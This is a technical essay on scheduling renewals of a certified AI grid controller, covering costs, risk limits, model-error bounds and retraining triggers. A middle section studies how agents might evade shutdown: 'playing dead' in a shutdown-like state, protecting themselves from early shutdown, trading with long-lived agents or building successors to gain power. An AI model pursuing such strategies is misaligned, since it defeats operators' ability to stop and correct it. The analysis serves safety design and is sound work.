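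The renewal cost may also depend on the interval, because reviewers have more changes to examine after a longer term. If £30,000 of the £90,000 comes from reviewing 30 days of changes at £1,000 a day, the operator pays that daily amount at any interval. The formula then includes only the remaining £60,000, and the best interval is about 24 days. The formula also excludes the salaries of a permanent review team, because the operator pays them at any interval. Removing the full £50,000 for review gives 20 days.

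Very short intervals can cause problems if one renewal starts before the last has finished. *Optimal Digital Twinning of Random Systems with Twinning Rate Constraints* (2024) studied software copies that engineers keep synchronised with a physical system. When synchronisation was slow, more frequent updates sometimes increased the cost, and it was better to wait for the latest update to finish before starting another.

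The formula also assumes that the system will run indefinitely. Near the end of the system's life, a renewal has less time to recover its cost. Suppose that a new controller enters service H days before the operator retires the system. One more renewal, halfway through those H days, saves aH²/4, which exceeds K only if H is greater than 2√(K/a), or about 42 days. An operator who installs a new controller 40 days before retirement therefore has no financial reason to renew it again, though renewing an older controller during those 40 days may still save money. Regol and colleagues saw a strong effect of this kind in a short test on electricity prices. When retraining was cheap, the best possible schedule retrained 5.6 times on average. When it cost nine times as much, the best schedule didn't retrain at all, whereas the square-root rule would suggest retraining about a third as often.

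Rare catastrophes are the most serious problem. If a violation blacks out a city and costs £2 billion, a 0.00004 risk of one at each switchover adds an expected £80,000 to every renewal. This raises K to £170,000 and the best interval to 41 days. But an ageing model also makes a violation more likely, which raises a and shortens the interval again. Nobody can measure either probability precisely, and a tenfold error in one of them could change the best interval by weeks. The £2 billion is also an average over many possible blackouts, most of which will never happen. If one does happen, the people affected may not accept that cheaper renewals justified it. The operator should therefore leave such losses out of K and a, and set a separate limit on their probability.

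## Check the interval against safety limits

In the grid example, the average probability of a safety violation must not exceed 12 in a million per day, or about one violation in 228 years. It would exceed this limit with the 30-day interval, which has the lowest cost. The operator has to shorten the interval to 20 days, or less if the controller's data are already old when it enters service.

The calculation is based on reliability engineering and on theory about controllers trained in imperfect models. Nobody appears to have measured these risks for a verified controller, so the figures are again invented.

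### From the modelled risk to the real risk

A certificate limits the probability of a violation in the world model, but the probability on the real grid may be higher. The operator needs an upper limit on that difference. The usual measure is the **total variation distance**, the largest difference between the probability of any event in the model and its probability on the real grid. If the chance of a frequency drop in the next minute is 10% in the model and 12% on the real grid, the distance is at least 0.02.

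Let δₜ be the largest distance, over all states and commands, between the modelled and true probabilities for the next state at step t. Let Dₜ be the distance between the modelled and true probabilities of everything that happens up to step t.

1. The model and the grid start in the same state, so D₀ = 0.
2. Imagine a hybrid that follows the real grid up to step t − 1 and the model for step t. It differs from the real grid only in the last step, so by at most δₜ. It differs from the model only in the earlier history, so by at most Dₜ₋₁.
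3. The distance between the real grid and the model is at most the sum of these two distances, so Dₜ ≤ Dₜ₋₁ + δₜ.
4. Repeating this for n steps gives Dₙ ≤ δ₁ + … + δₙ.

A violation is an event in the history. If the certificate limits its probability in the model to p, then

true violation probability ≤ p + δ₁ + … + δₙ

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) proved this bound in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* and applied it to a simulated drone. They trained a policy in a simple model where the drone tilts to any commanded angle instantly. In the full simulation, a second controller produces the tilt with a lag. The drone crossed a forbidden line only when this controller was slow and poorly damped. With better settings, it never crossed the line in 100 flights per setting. This fits the theory, but 100 flights without a crossing only show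 that the risk per flight is probably below 3%.

Their total error stays below a fixed limit because tilt errors die away and the total change in the commanded angle is assumed to be limited. But if a model goes stale and its error grows in proportion to its age, the total error over a term grows with the square of the term's length.

### Why the bound is often loose

The bound is closely related to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to bound the error in a policy's expected reward when the model is wrong. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the lemma in the same two stages, first comparing whole histories and then breaking the difference down by step.

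Adding up the errors can give a total above 100%, which is impossible for a probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking how much the modelled and true probabilities overlap. If they differ by at most δ in each step, they still share at least (1 − δ)ⁿ of their probability after n steps. When the state records whether a violation has occurred, this gives

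true violation probability ≤ p + 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

With an error of 1% per step over 200 steps, the simple sum adds 200 percentage points to the certified risk. The improved bound adds 87, which still makes the result useless as a safety guarantee. For errors small enough to be acceptable, the two bounds are almost equal.

Better mathematics alone won't help much. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the model has a state that the system never leaves, but the real system leaves it with probability δ at each step. If leaving counts as a violation, the improved bound is exact. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how engineers train the model.

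Most errors are much less harmful than this worst case, but the bound counts each one as a step towards a violation. Suppose the model's forecast of demand in the next minute has a standard deviation of 50 MW and a mean that is 10 MW too low. The batteries can easily cover 10 MW, but the distance between the forecast and true bell curves is about 0.08, so the sum exceeds 100% after 13 one-minute steps.

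*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states the policy visits, instead of the largest error in any state. This helps if the model is inaccurate only in states the controller never reaches, but not with the 10 MW error, which occurs in every state.

### Why the true difference is hard to know

The bound also requires an upper limit on the difference between the model and the real grid. Data can't supply one without further assumptions. Hore and Barber (2026) proved this for continuous quantities such as frequency in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. Any method that gives a valid upper limit with 95% confidence must return 1, the largest possible difference, at least 95% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical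 and however many measurements the engineers collect. Two sets of continuous measurements practically never share an exact value, so the data can't rule out that the distributions have no values in common.

It is easier to show that a model is wrong. If engineers find that an event, such as a frequency drop, happens more often than the model predicts, this gives them a lower limit on the distance.

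Sorting the measurements into a finite number of categories makes an upper limit possible but requires a lot of data. With K categories, the number of samples needed just to distinguish identical distributions from ones that differ by a fixed amount grows as K^(2/3). For a million categories, that is 10,000 samples, before constant factors. Hore and Barber propose adding the same random noise to both distributions before comparing them, which gives valid upper and lower limits on the distance between the blurred distributions. But blurring can hide a difference, so the engineers must still assume that the true probabilities vary smoothly.

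The grid's risk limit requires far greater precision than any of these methods offers. The model-error risk rate, r, is 0.0000008 per day for each day of the model's age. If the operator derived r from the trajectory bound, a day-old model could be wrong by at most one part in 1.8 billion at each one-minute step.

It is more practical to use the ranges in the world model. While the grid stays within them, the certificate covers it and staleness adds no risk. Suppose that the probability of the grid having left the ranges grows by 0.1 percentage points a day, and that outside them a violation occurs with a probability of 0.08% a day. Then

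r = 0.001 × 0.0008 = 0.0000008

Engineers can study the first factor by checking how long the assumptions of past models held, and the second by simulating conditions outside the ranges with the backup policy in place. Both are hard to establish. The first factor, the chance that the grid has left the ranges, is 2% after 20 days. Even if the assumptions of 24 past models had all held for 20 days, the 95% upper confidence limit on that chance would be about 12%, so the rest of the case for r has to come from engineering arguments.

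### Risk per term and risk per day

The risk over a term of T days has three sources. The switchover adds q once. The base risk, m, is what the certificate allows even if the model is right, and it adds mT. The risk from model error rises from rL a day to r(L + T) a day, where L is the lead time, so it adds rLT + rT²/2. In total, the probability of a violation during the term is at most

q + mT + rLT + rT²/2

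For the grid, q = 0.00004 and m = 0.000002. We assume for now that the data are new at the start, so L = 0.

Dalrymple's certificates limit the risk over a whole term, so an operator who allowed the same risk for every term, whatever its length, could approve a dangerous schedule. Suppose the limit were 240 in a million per term. A one-day term, with a risk of about 42 in a million, would pass, but 365 such terms add up to a yearly risk of 1.5%. A 20-day term would exactly meet the limit, but its yearly risk is 0.44%, less than a third as much.

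The limit should therefore apply to a fixed amount of time, such as a day or a year. Dividing the risk per term by T gives the average daily risk:

R(T) = q/T + m + rL + rT/2

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides a total risk limit among the steps of a task. If the number of steps is fixed, each step can receive an equal share. A backup policy takes over whenever the main policy proposes an action that is too risky for the current share. If the task has no end, the shares must add up to the same total, so they shrink towards zero. A grid controller that runs for years can't stay within such a limit, because every switchover adds the same risk again. The operator has to accept a constant rate of risk instead.

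The grid's limit of 12 in a million per day applies to the average daily risk, which allows 0.44% over a year. Applying it to every day would forbid all renewals, because the risk on the day of a switchover is at least 42 in a million. An operator may still want a separate, higher limit for the worst day. On the last day of a 20-day term, model error and base risk alone come to 18 in a million.

### Which intervals meet the limit

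The table gives the average daily risk in millionths. The cost comes from the formula for renewals and staleness.

| Interval in days | Switchovers | Base risk | Model error | Total | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 0.4 | 42.4 | £90,100 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 | £18,500 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | £10,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | £6,500 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 2 | 12 | 15.3 | £6,000 |

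Intervals from 5 to 20 days meet the limit of 12. The operator switches controllers too often below 5 days, and the model gets too old above 20 days. The cost falls as the interval lengthens towards 30 days, so the cheapest permitted interval is 20 days. It costs £6,500 a day, 8% more than the unrestricted optimum.

The interval with the lowest risk is

√(2q/r) = 10 days

This has the same form as the formula for the lowest cost, except that switchover risk replaces the renewal cost and model-error risk replaces the staleness cost. Shortening the interval below ten days makes the grid less safe and more expensive to run.

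In general, if the limit is M, let b = M − m − rL. The allowed intervals lie between

T = (b − √(b² − 2qr))/r and T = (b + √(b² − 2qr))/r

If b is negative or b² is less than 2qr, no interval meets the limit.

Errors in the estimates matter much more for a safety limit than for the cost formula. If r is 25% higher than the operator thinks, a 20-day interval has a risk of 14 in a million, and the longest permitted interval falls to about 14 days. If q is ten times higher, because the backup fails more often after a faulty switchover, the lowest possible risk is 27 in a million. The operator should therefore use cautious upper limits for q, m and r instead of best guesses. If the figures in the example were only best guesses, 15 days would be a safer choice than 20. It costs £7,500 a day and would still meet the safety limit if r were about a fifth higher.

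### How lead time uses up the allowance

Lead time adds rL to the risk on every day of the term, and no choice of interval can remove it.

| Lead time | Allowed intervals, in whole days | Lowest permitted cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 20 | £6,500 |
| 1 day | 6 to 17 | £7,190 |
| 2 days | 8 to 13 | £8,620 |
| 2.5 days | 10 only | £10,500 |
| More than 2.5 days | None | – |

This is a serious problem in the example, because the review alone takes five working days. With a lead time of seven days, even the best interval has a risk of about 15.6 in a million.

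Safer switchovers wouldn't be enough. Halving q would still leave the lowest risk at 13.3 in a million, and even with no switchover risk, the longest permitted interval would be 11 days. Halving r would work better because it reduces the risk from the lead time as well as from the term. It would allow any interval from 7 to 29 days. Wider ranges in the world model could halve r, though at a higher running cost. Starting the review earlier would also help.

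A long lead time affects the safety check much more than it affects cost. A ten-day lead time left the cheapest interval unchanged, but under this safety limit it would prevent the operator from running the controller at all.

### Tests that cause failures

Engineers who test safety equipment face a similar trade-off. An emergency valve may have a fault that nobody notices until the valve has to close. If such faults arise at a rate λ and engineers test the valve at intervals of T, the valve is out of order for about λT/2 of the time on average. This has the same form as the model-error term, rT/2. With one such fault every 50 years, the valve is out of order 1% of the time if engineers test it every year and 0.5% if they test it every six months.

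Engineers call these checks proof tests, and the calculation is common under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers choose a test interval that meets the standard's reliability target. For equipment that works continuously, that target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, which supports setting the limit per unit of time. The grid's limit of 12 in a million a day equals 0.5 in a million an hour, which would fall in the second lowest of the standard's four safety levels.

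Testing can itself cause harm, though the simplest version of the proof-test formula assumes it doesn't. Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992) studied this problem for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*. The related paper *Including test errors in evaluating surveillance test intervals* describes how a test can trip the reactor (shut it down suddenly) or wear out the equipment. The method compares the risk a test adds with the risk it removes by finding faults. The examples include steam valves, protection against turbines spinning too fast, and emergency diesel generators. Choi and Jiang model how the test interval for a shutdown system in a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, affects the chance of core damage through both needless trips and undetected faults.

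The operator can use the same comparison to decide whether to split a term in half. The extra switchover adds q to the risk, and the fresher model removes rT²/4. Splitting a 20-day term adds 40 in a million and removes 80, so the grid becomes safer. Splitting a ten-day term adds 40 in a million and removes only 20, so the grid becomes less safe.

Regulators have sometimes found that they required tests too often. In 1995, the US regulator began to let nuclear plants with good records test their containment buildings for leaks once every ten years instead of three times. It had estimated that even intervals of up to 20 years would increase risk imperceptibly. An analysis of the Maanshan plant in Taiwan also found that tripling the test interval of the reactor protection system had no significant effect on risk. But these results don't justify waiting as long to renew a controller, because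 a renewal replaces a model that is expected to become wrong, while a leak test only checks equipment that should not have changed.

### Whether shutdown survives an error in the model

An operator can disconnect a simple grid controller without its cooperation, but a more capable agent that plans its own actions might avoid being shut down. Engineers may have proved that the agent shuts down on time in the world model, but the real world will differ a little from the model.

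*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether such differences matter. Its positive result covers agents that pursue a known reward almost perfectly. Roughly, if every policy within a margin ε of the best one reaches a shutdown state in at most N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best one does so in at most N + 1 steps. Two environments are similar if their states offer similar rewards and lead to similar states.

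The result requires that no other state closely resemble shutdown, because otherwise the agent may "play dead". In the counterexample, the new environment contains a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but gives the agent a tiny reward and a small chance of escaping at each step. The agent behaves as before, enters this state, stays there for a long time and then resumes its activities. All nearly optimal policies avoid real shutdown, although the environment has hardly changed. A standby mode from which software can reconnect itself to the grid might be such a state. Shutdown by a physical switch that cuts the controller's connection would be much easier to tell apart from other states.

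Gunter and colleagues also studied fixed policies whose output changes smoothly with their input, which can include language models. For small enough changes to the environment, the probability of shutdown can't fall faster than a rate that depends on how quickly the agent normally shuts down. If the environment has one shutdown state and the relevant eigenvalue is 0.99, which corresponds to roughly a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the rate is about 10,000. A change to the environment of 0.00001, by their measure, could then reduce the probability of shutdown by as much as ten percentage points.

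The researchers acknowledge that both results may apply only to changes too small to be of practical use. They also define safety narrowly, counting an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists at first or does damage beforehand. The work is purely mathematical, so an operator should treat it mainly as a reason to look for states that resemble shutdown.

### The limit from incentives

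Dalrymple's shutdown timer is a training penalty for an agent that hasn't shut down by its deadline. Let G be the most the agent could gain in task rewards by behaving differently, and let the penalty be C times G. If the agent misses the deadline with probability f, its expected penalty is fCG, and it can gain at most G in return. So if some policy can shut the agent down on time with certainty, f is at most 1/C for an optimal agent. With C = 100, the agent shuts down on time with a probability of at least 99%.

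Earlier researchers tried to build an agent that accepts being switched off by a button, but found it hard to avoid giving the agent a reason either to prevent people from pressing the button or to make them press it. A timer removes this problem because the deadline arrives whatever the agent does. But the timer doesn't make the agent accept correction before then.

Dalrymple's example is a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry. If taking over the world requires at least a day, the robot has no reason to begin. But it might need only two minutes to protect itself from being switched off. This might be worthwhile if it saw more than a 20% chance of an early shutdown, because it would give up a fifth of its time to avoid a greater expected loss.

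The time an agent would need to gain lasting control therefore sets a separate limit on how far ahead it should plan. This limit may be much shorter than the interval based on cost and risk. A 20-day term is 2,880 times the robot's ten minutes. An operator could keep the 20-day certificate but give the agent a series of shorter tasks, each with its own deadline. The operator should then give the agent a terminal value for the batteries' charge instead of letting it plan beyond its expiry.

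The objections to the timer, several of them from readers of Dalrymple's proposal, are theoretical, as is the proposal itself.

John Wentworth pointed out that a short-lived agent could trade with other agents, which may have long-term goals. The laundry robot could build a lasting machine that gathers resources, and promise those resources to anyone who helps with the laundry now. A grid controller might similarly accept cheap power tonight in return for favouring a supplier next year. Dalrymple agreed that the timer doesn't prevent this. He claimed only that it avoids the extra incentives of an agent that plans for an unlimited future. Another reader added that a chain of short-lived agents could trade with one another and seek power over the long term without any of them planning that far ahead.

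**Successor agents.** An agent that can build or modify other agents has no particular reason to give them deadlines. It may even want a successor to make sure that the original agent's shutdown works. Dalrymple guessed that the small gain in certainty would not make a successor worth building. The reader who had raised the problem replied that an agent that finishes its task with half a day left may have nothing better to do. Dalrymple then saw promise in combining the timer with a limited goal, so that the agent minimizes its energy use once it has done well enough.

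The strength of this incentive depends on the penalty, C. If shutdown fails 0.1% of the time and C = 100, removing that risk is worth 0.001 × 100 = 10% of the most the agent could gain from its task, which seems enough to justify some effort. A smaller penalty weakens the incentive, but it also weakens the guarantee that the agent will shut down.

An agent that isn't sure what time it is may carry on in case the deadline hasn't arrived, or keep some control over the world in case its shutdown fails. Dalrymple answered that the agent needs neither precaution if at least one policy is certain to shut it down. He considered such certainty a reasonable approximation but admitted that no real action is perfectly reliable. His critic thought that a careful agent would never assign a probability of exactly one to any outcome.

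**Imperfect training.** The guarantee covers only optimal agents. An agent trained in a complex environment is only approximately optimal, and it might pursue goals without a time limit in unfamiliar situations. Dalrymple raised this problem himself and considered it the main obstacle to using the timer in practice.

Renewal may also teach a controller to prepare for later terms if its training rewards carry over from one term to the next. Dalrymple supported pausing an agent by default and deciding each time whether to continue, but only if training doesn't credit the agent for what happens after the pause. An operator who trains each new controller from the previous one should therefore calculate the rewards for each term separately.

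### Harm that lasts beyond the term

A short term limits how long a controller runs, but not how much damage it can do in that time, and disconnecting it afterwards does not repair the damage. Grid failures can spread in seconds, and a wrong command can destroy a transformer that takes months to replace.

Even a controller that breaks nothing can influence events after it expires. It might sign a five-year supply contract, change the settings of other equipment or give another program access to the batteries. Its ordinary behaviour also shapes the measurements that engineers use for the next world model. A series of controllers can therefore push the grid in the same direction for years, although each runs for only 20 days. If an early mistake becomes part of the data, later controllers may treat its effects as normal.

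The safety specification has to cover effects that outlast the controller. For the grid, it could forbid contracts that run past the controller's expiry date and require the controller to hand back all access rights. Engineers could also keep a fixed set of older measurements and compare each new model with it to detect slow changes. A controller that runs for an hour needs these restrictions as much as one that runs for 20 days.

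## Decide whether a date, a warning signal or both should start a renewal

So far the operator has renewed the controller on a fixed date. It could instead renew when a monitor finds a mismatch between the grid and the world model, or it could use both a monitor and a latest date and renew at whichever comes first. Using both is probably best for the grid. The monitor saves money by catching abrupt changes early, but it doesn't justify a term longer than the 20 days that the safety limit allows when the data are new.

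The theory of such triggers comes from control engineering, and the retraining experiments come from machine learning. The experiments all measure how well models predict and what their errors cost. None involves a controller with a safety proof, so they help an operator compare the costs of the three rules but not their safety.

### Triggers in control theory

Many digital controllers take measurements and send commands at fixed intervals. In **event-triggered control**, a device sends new information only when the system has deviated too far from a model's prediction. In **self-triggered control**, the controller uses its model at each update to calculate when the next one is due, so nothing has to monitor the system for that deviation between updates.

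A renewal date is self-triggered if the engineers recalculate it at every renewal. In the solar-roof example, a certificate that covers up to 155,000 unregistered roofs lasts 100 days. If a new subsidy doubles the number of roofs that installers can add each day, the certificate lasts only 50 days. A self-triggered date needs no live monitor, but it is wrong if the engineers have misjudged how fast installers can work.

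Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning*, used a trigger to decide when to replace a model. Their devices communicate only when a prediction is too inaccurate, so the model also predicts how often they will communicate. If the actual rate differs significantly from this prediction, the model is probably wrong, and the system learns a new one. For linear systems with bell-curve noise, the paper proves that such triggers work, using inequalities that limit how far an average can stray by chance.

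Hoeffding's inequality is a standard example. Suppose the grid's devices should need a correction every 10 minutes on average, the gaps between corrections are independent, and no gap exceeds 30 minutes. If the model is right, the average of n gaps differs from 10 minutes by κ or more with a probability of at most η, where

κ = 30 × √(ln(2/η)/(2n))

With n = 100 and η = 5%, κ is about 4.1 minutes, so the monitor raises an alarm if the average gap is below 5.9 minutes or above 14.1. A hundred gaps take about 17 hours, so repeating the test continually could produce a false alarm every two weeks. With η = 0.1%, false alarms would be almost two years apart, but the average would have to fall below 4.2 minutes or rise above 15.8 to trigger an alarm. Using 400 gaps halves κ but takes almost three days. *Event-triggered Pulse Control with Model Learning (if Necessary)* (2019) describes the same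 trade-off between keeping an inaccurate model and replacing a perfect one.

The method closest to a renewal is in *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019). It compares the cost of running a controller with the cost its model predicts. If the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the system learns a new model, then computes a new controller and a new trigger. The threshold takes false alarms into account, since no threshold can rule them out. A grid operator could monitor the cost of fuel and battery charging this way, though the method is for linear systems.

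In *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning*, Schlor, Solowjow and Trimpe (2022) propose a more cautious response to an alarm. Their method tracks the system's parameters and the uncertainty in each estimate. When an estimate leaves its confidence region, the method runs experiments on the system and updates the model only once the uncertainty is small enough. They tested it on a simulated electric motor. On a live grid, an experiment might involve disturbing the frequency on purpose, which the operator could allow only if the certificate covers it.

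An alarm can result from a poor model as well as from a change on the grid. According to the survey *Machine Learning in Event-Triggered Control* (2020), these triggers are also useful when the initial model is poor. If an alarm comes a few days after a renewal, engineers should check the new model for mistakes before they look for changes on the grid.

### Schedules against triggers in 3,933 simulations

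The most direct comparison of the rules is Sawan Dasari's *When to Retrain*, a preprint from August 2026. It covers 3,933 runs on artificial data, records of attacks on computer networks, and loan defaults. All runs used a simple linear classifier and one of four rules:

- **Fixed schedule:** retrain at equal intervals.
- **Error threshold:** retrain when the error rate over a recent window is too high. For the artificial data, the window was 200 predictions and the limit was 27%, compared with a normal error rate of about 24%.
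- **Statistical detector:** retrain when ADWIN, a standard test, finds that recent errors differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain.
- **No retraining.**

Each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrains. The artificial streams had 10,000 steps, with the first change in the middle. Training and deploying a new model took 11, 105 or 520 steps in the main tests, and between 3 and 2,050 in additional ones. Until the new model was deployed, the old one stayed in use and no other retrain could start.

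The table shows the average accuracy after the first change on the artificial data, for models that stayed frozen between retrains.

| Rule | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule beat both triggers by 9 to 16 percentage points under abrupt and gradual change. The triggers did better under recurring change, but even the larger lead, 4.1 points, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The schedule also did best on the real data. After an abrupt change in the network data, it was 88% accurate, compared with 78% for the error threshold and 62% for the detector. This evidence is weaker because there were only three versions of each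 real stream.

The error threshold failed mainly because of false alarms. With the shortest delay, it used all its retrains on noise before the change and had none left afterwards. When it ran out also depended on luck. In the calibration runs, the same settings used all five retrains before the change on two streams and after it on the third.

The detector had the opposite problem. It used only 30% of its budget when change was gradual, because the difference between old and recent errors was rarely sharp enough to trigger a retrain. With the longest delay, it used 23% on average across all types of change, partly because a retrain already in progress blocked some new ones.

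The fixed schedule could also miss retrains. With a budget of 20, it was due to retrain every 500 steps, but each retrain took up to 520, so it skipped every other date and retrained only about ten times. Similarly, a grid operator with a 20-day schedule and a 21-day renewal process would start a renewal only every 40 days, long after each certificate had expired.

The longest delay unexpectedly raised the error threshold's accuracy from 49% to 72% after an abrupt change. False alarms couldn't start another retrain while one was in progress, so some of the budget was left when the change came. An operator could get the same benefit without the delay by setting a minimum time between triggered renewals.

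The fixed budget partly caused these failures. A grid operator that wastes a renewal on a false alarm loses £90,000, but it can usually pay for another when the grid changes. Dasari also set the error threshold only slightly above the normal error rate, which made false alarms likely. The results are good evidence against a badly tuned trigger with a fixed budget, but weaker evidence against triggers in general. Dasari did not test a schedule combined with a trigger, but suggests doing so in future work.

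### Studies in which triggers did better

Triggers tend to do better when they account for the cost of retraining. An early example is CARA, an algorithm that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis published in 2023. It uses past data to estimate the cost of keeping an outdated model, then tunes a retraining rule to the cost of retraining. One version retrains when the estimated cost of staleness exceeds a threshold, another when the accumulated cost does, and a third at fixed intervals.

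On nine combinations of data and queries, CARA's threshold rule and the fixed interval both came closer to the best schedule in hindsight than two standard drift detectors did. The fixed interval was the best of all the rules in two of the nine cases. In two tests with gradual change, however, it cost 85% and 79% more than the best schedule, while the threshold cost 46% and 34% more. This contradicts the result for gradual change in *When to Retrain*, probably because CARA's threshold measures the loss from staleness and depends on the price of retraining.

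Regol and colleagues went further by predicting the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the old model. Their method retrains when that lowers the 95th percentile of the predicted cost, a cautious estimate that makes the rule less sensitive to bad forecasts. It had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets and was a close second to CARA's threshold on the other. Compared with CARA's fixed interval, it reduced the total cost by between 2% and 19%. The drift detectors did not use the cost of retraining, so they triggered retraining equally often whether that cost was high or low.

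A trigger can also have a budget without running out of it early. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, treat overspending as a debt, Q, which changes at each step as follows:

next Q = max(0, Q + cost of any update − allowance)

The algorithm updates the model only if the expected improvement exceeds a threshold that rises with the debt. Suppose a grid operator allows one renewal every 20 days on average. Each renewal adds 1 to the debt, and each day removes 0.05. If an alarm comes a week after the last renewal, the debt is still about 0.65, so another renewal requires a larger expected improvement than it would after three weeks.

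Piaseczny and colleagues tested this rule on image data with an allowance of one update every ten steps. It beat a fixed schedule with the same allowance under all four patterns of change in the two main datasets. Its lead was usually largest when the data changed in sudden bursts or spikes, at up to 18 percentage points, and was less than two points in two of the slower cases. Two simpler triggers also kept track of the allowance but sometimes did worse than the schedule, so tracking alone was not enough. The updates were short training steps without the delay that *When to Retrain* includes, so they were much quicker than a renewal with a new proof.

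The best rule can depend on the penalty for retraining. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared six rules on 13 data streams and subtracted a penalty for each retrain from the number of correct predictions. The table gives three rules' average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Cost of a retrain, in prediction errors | Fixed interval | Drift detector | No retraining |
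|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.15 | 4.46 |
| 100 | 2.92 | 2.69 | 3.77 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 3.54 |

The fixed schedule did better when retraining was cheap and the detector did better when it was expensive, but neither difference was statistically significant. On a stream of poker hands with almost no drift, the fixed schedule retrained 379 times with no benefit. The comparison also puts schedules at a disadvantage, because it used the same interval at every retraining cost. Under the square-root formula, an operator would make the interval about 14 times as long if renewals became 200 times as expensive.

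There is also a theoretical argument against fixed schedules. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues, 2025) studies sudden changes under a limited training budget. The best timing depends on whether the expected time until the next change increases the longer current conditions have lasted. If it never increases, the provider should train at full capacity immediately after a change until it reaches the spending limit, then stop until the next change. If it increases, the provider should wait before training. In a simulation of the first case, the best policy reduced average loss by up to 72% compared with training at a constant rate.

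Both cases can occur on a grid. Suppose most power lines that go out of service are back within three days, but those still out after a week usually stay out for months. It then makes sense to wait a week before paying for a new model, as long as the current certificate covers operation without the line. However, the theory assumes that the provider notices every change at once. It is therefore compatible with the results in *When to Retrain*, where triggers did badly because they missed changes or reacted to noise. A trigger beats a schedule if its detector is good enough, and an operator can check this by testing both on its own past data.

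### Updating the model continuously

In *When to Retrain*, the choice of rule hardly mattered when the classifier made a small adjustment after every prediction. On the artificial data, accuracy after the change was 77% under every rule, including no retraining, compared with an average of 66% for the fixed schedule with frozen models. None of the 54 comparisons between rules showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, even with the longest delays. On the loan data, never retraining was slightly better than the schedule, because a full retrain on a small set of recent data erased some of what the model had learned.

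Dasari concludes that anyone who can update a model continuously should do that before improving the trigger. But this result is for a linear classifier that receives the right answer immediately after each prediction. A grid controller receives data on how much power customers used within minutes, but it may never receive data on how the grid would have responded to a different command.

A verified controller can't copy this method directly, because its certificate applies to only one network. If the network's weights change overnight, even slightly, nobody has proved that the new version is safe. The engineers have three ways to allow some updating.

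They can leave the controller fixed and update only the forecasts it receives. If the certificate covers every forecast of demand between 20 and 45 GW, the forecasting program can learn continuously, and a simple check can limit its output to that range. The controller then makes better decisions while the proof stays valid.

They can also prove a whole set of controllers safe. Suppose the proof covers any value of ten chosen weights within 2% of the original. The controller may then adjust those weights during operation, as long as a checked program keeps them within that range. The proof must also cover changes to the weights during operation, because switching between safe controllers can cause instability. This makes the proof harder, and a 2% range may be too narrow to help much.

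The third option is to let an uncertified controller learn freely but pass every command through a certified filter, which replaces unsafe commands with those of the backup policy. The proof then covers only the filter and the backup policy. If the learning controller proposes many unsafe commands, the frequent replacements make the system more cautious and reduce its performance.

These options follow from what a certificate covers, and the retraining experiments don't test any of them. The options also leave the certificate's world model unchanged, so a new type of inverter can invalidate the proof however well the forecasts adapt. The certificate therefore still needs an expiry date. Continuous updating can lower the staleness cost rate, a, and so lengthen the lowest-cost interval, but it doesn't change the safety limit.

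### How a monitor changes the cost

Suppose a monitor promptly catches the changes that cause three quarters of the staleness loss. The remaining loss grows by £50 a day for each day of age, so the latest date with the lowest cost becomes

√(2 × £90,000/£50) = 60 days

instead of 30. This ignores the cost of the renewals that the monitor triggers. To include it, take the version of the grid on which abrupt changes arrive every 50 days on average and each costs £10,000 a day. The monitor notices three changes in four, or one every 67 days, and the operator renews the controller at once. Each triggered renewal also corrects the changes that the monitor missed, and the next term starts from that day.

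Let λ be the number of alarms per day, a′ the remaining staleness cost rate and T the latest date. Dividing the expected cost of a term by its expected length gives the daily cost:

C(T) = [K + a′(1 − (1 + λT)e^(−λT))/λ²] / [(1 − e^(−λT))/λ]

With λ = 0.015 and a′ = £50, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Latest date | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Date only | 30 days | £6,000 |
| Monitor only | None | £4,680 |
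| Monitor and latest date | 71 days | £3,530 |
| Date only, within the safety limit | 20 days | £6,500 |
| Monitor and latest date, within the safety limit | 20 days | £5,680 |

The combination is cheapest because renewing by the latest date corrects the changes that the monitor misses. The best date is 71 days instead of 60 because triggered renewals already correct some changes. But if the safety limit keeps the latest date at 20 days, the monitor saves only about £820 a day because it has little time to catch a change before the next scheduled renewal would correct it.

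The calculation so far assumes no false alarms. If each false alarm triggers a full renewal, one every 24 days cancels the whole saving when the operator can freely choose the latest date. With a 20-day limit, one every two months cancels it. The Hoeffding monitor with η = 5% could raise a false alarm every two weeks, and at that rate it would lose money in both cases.

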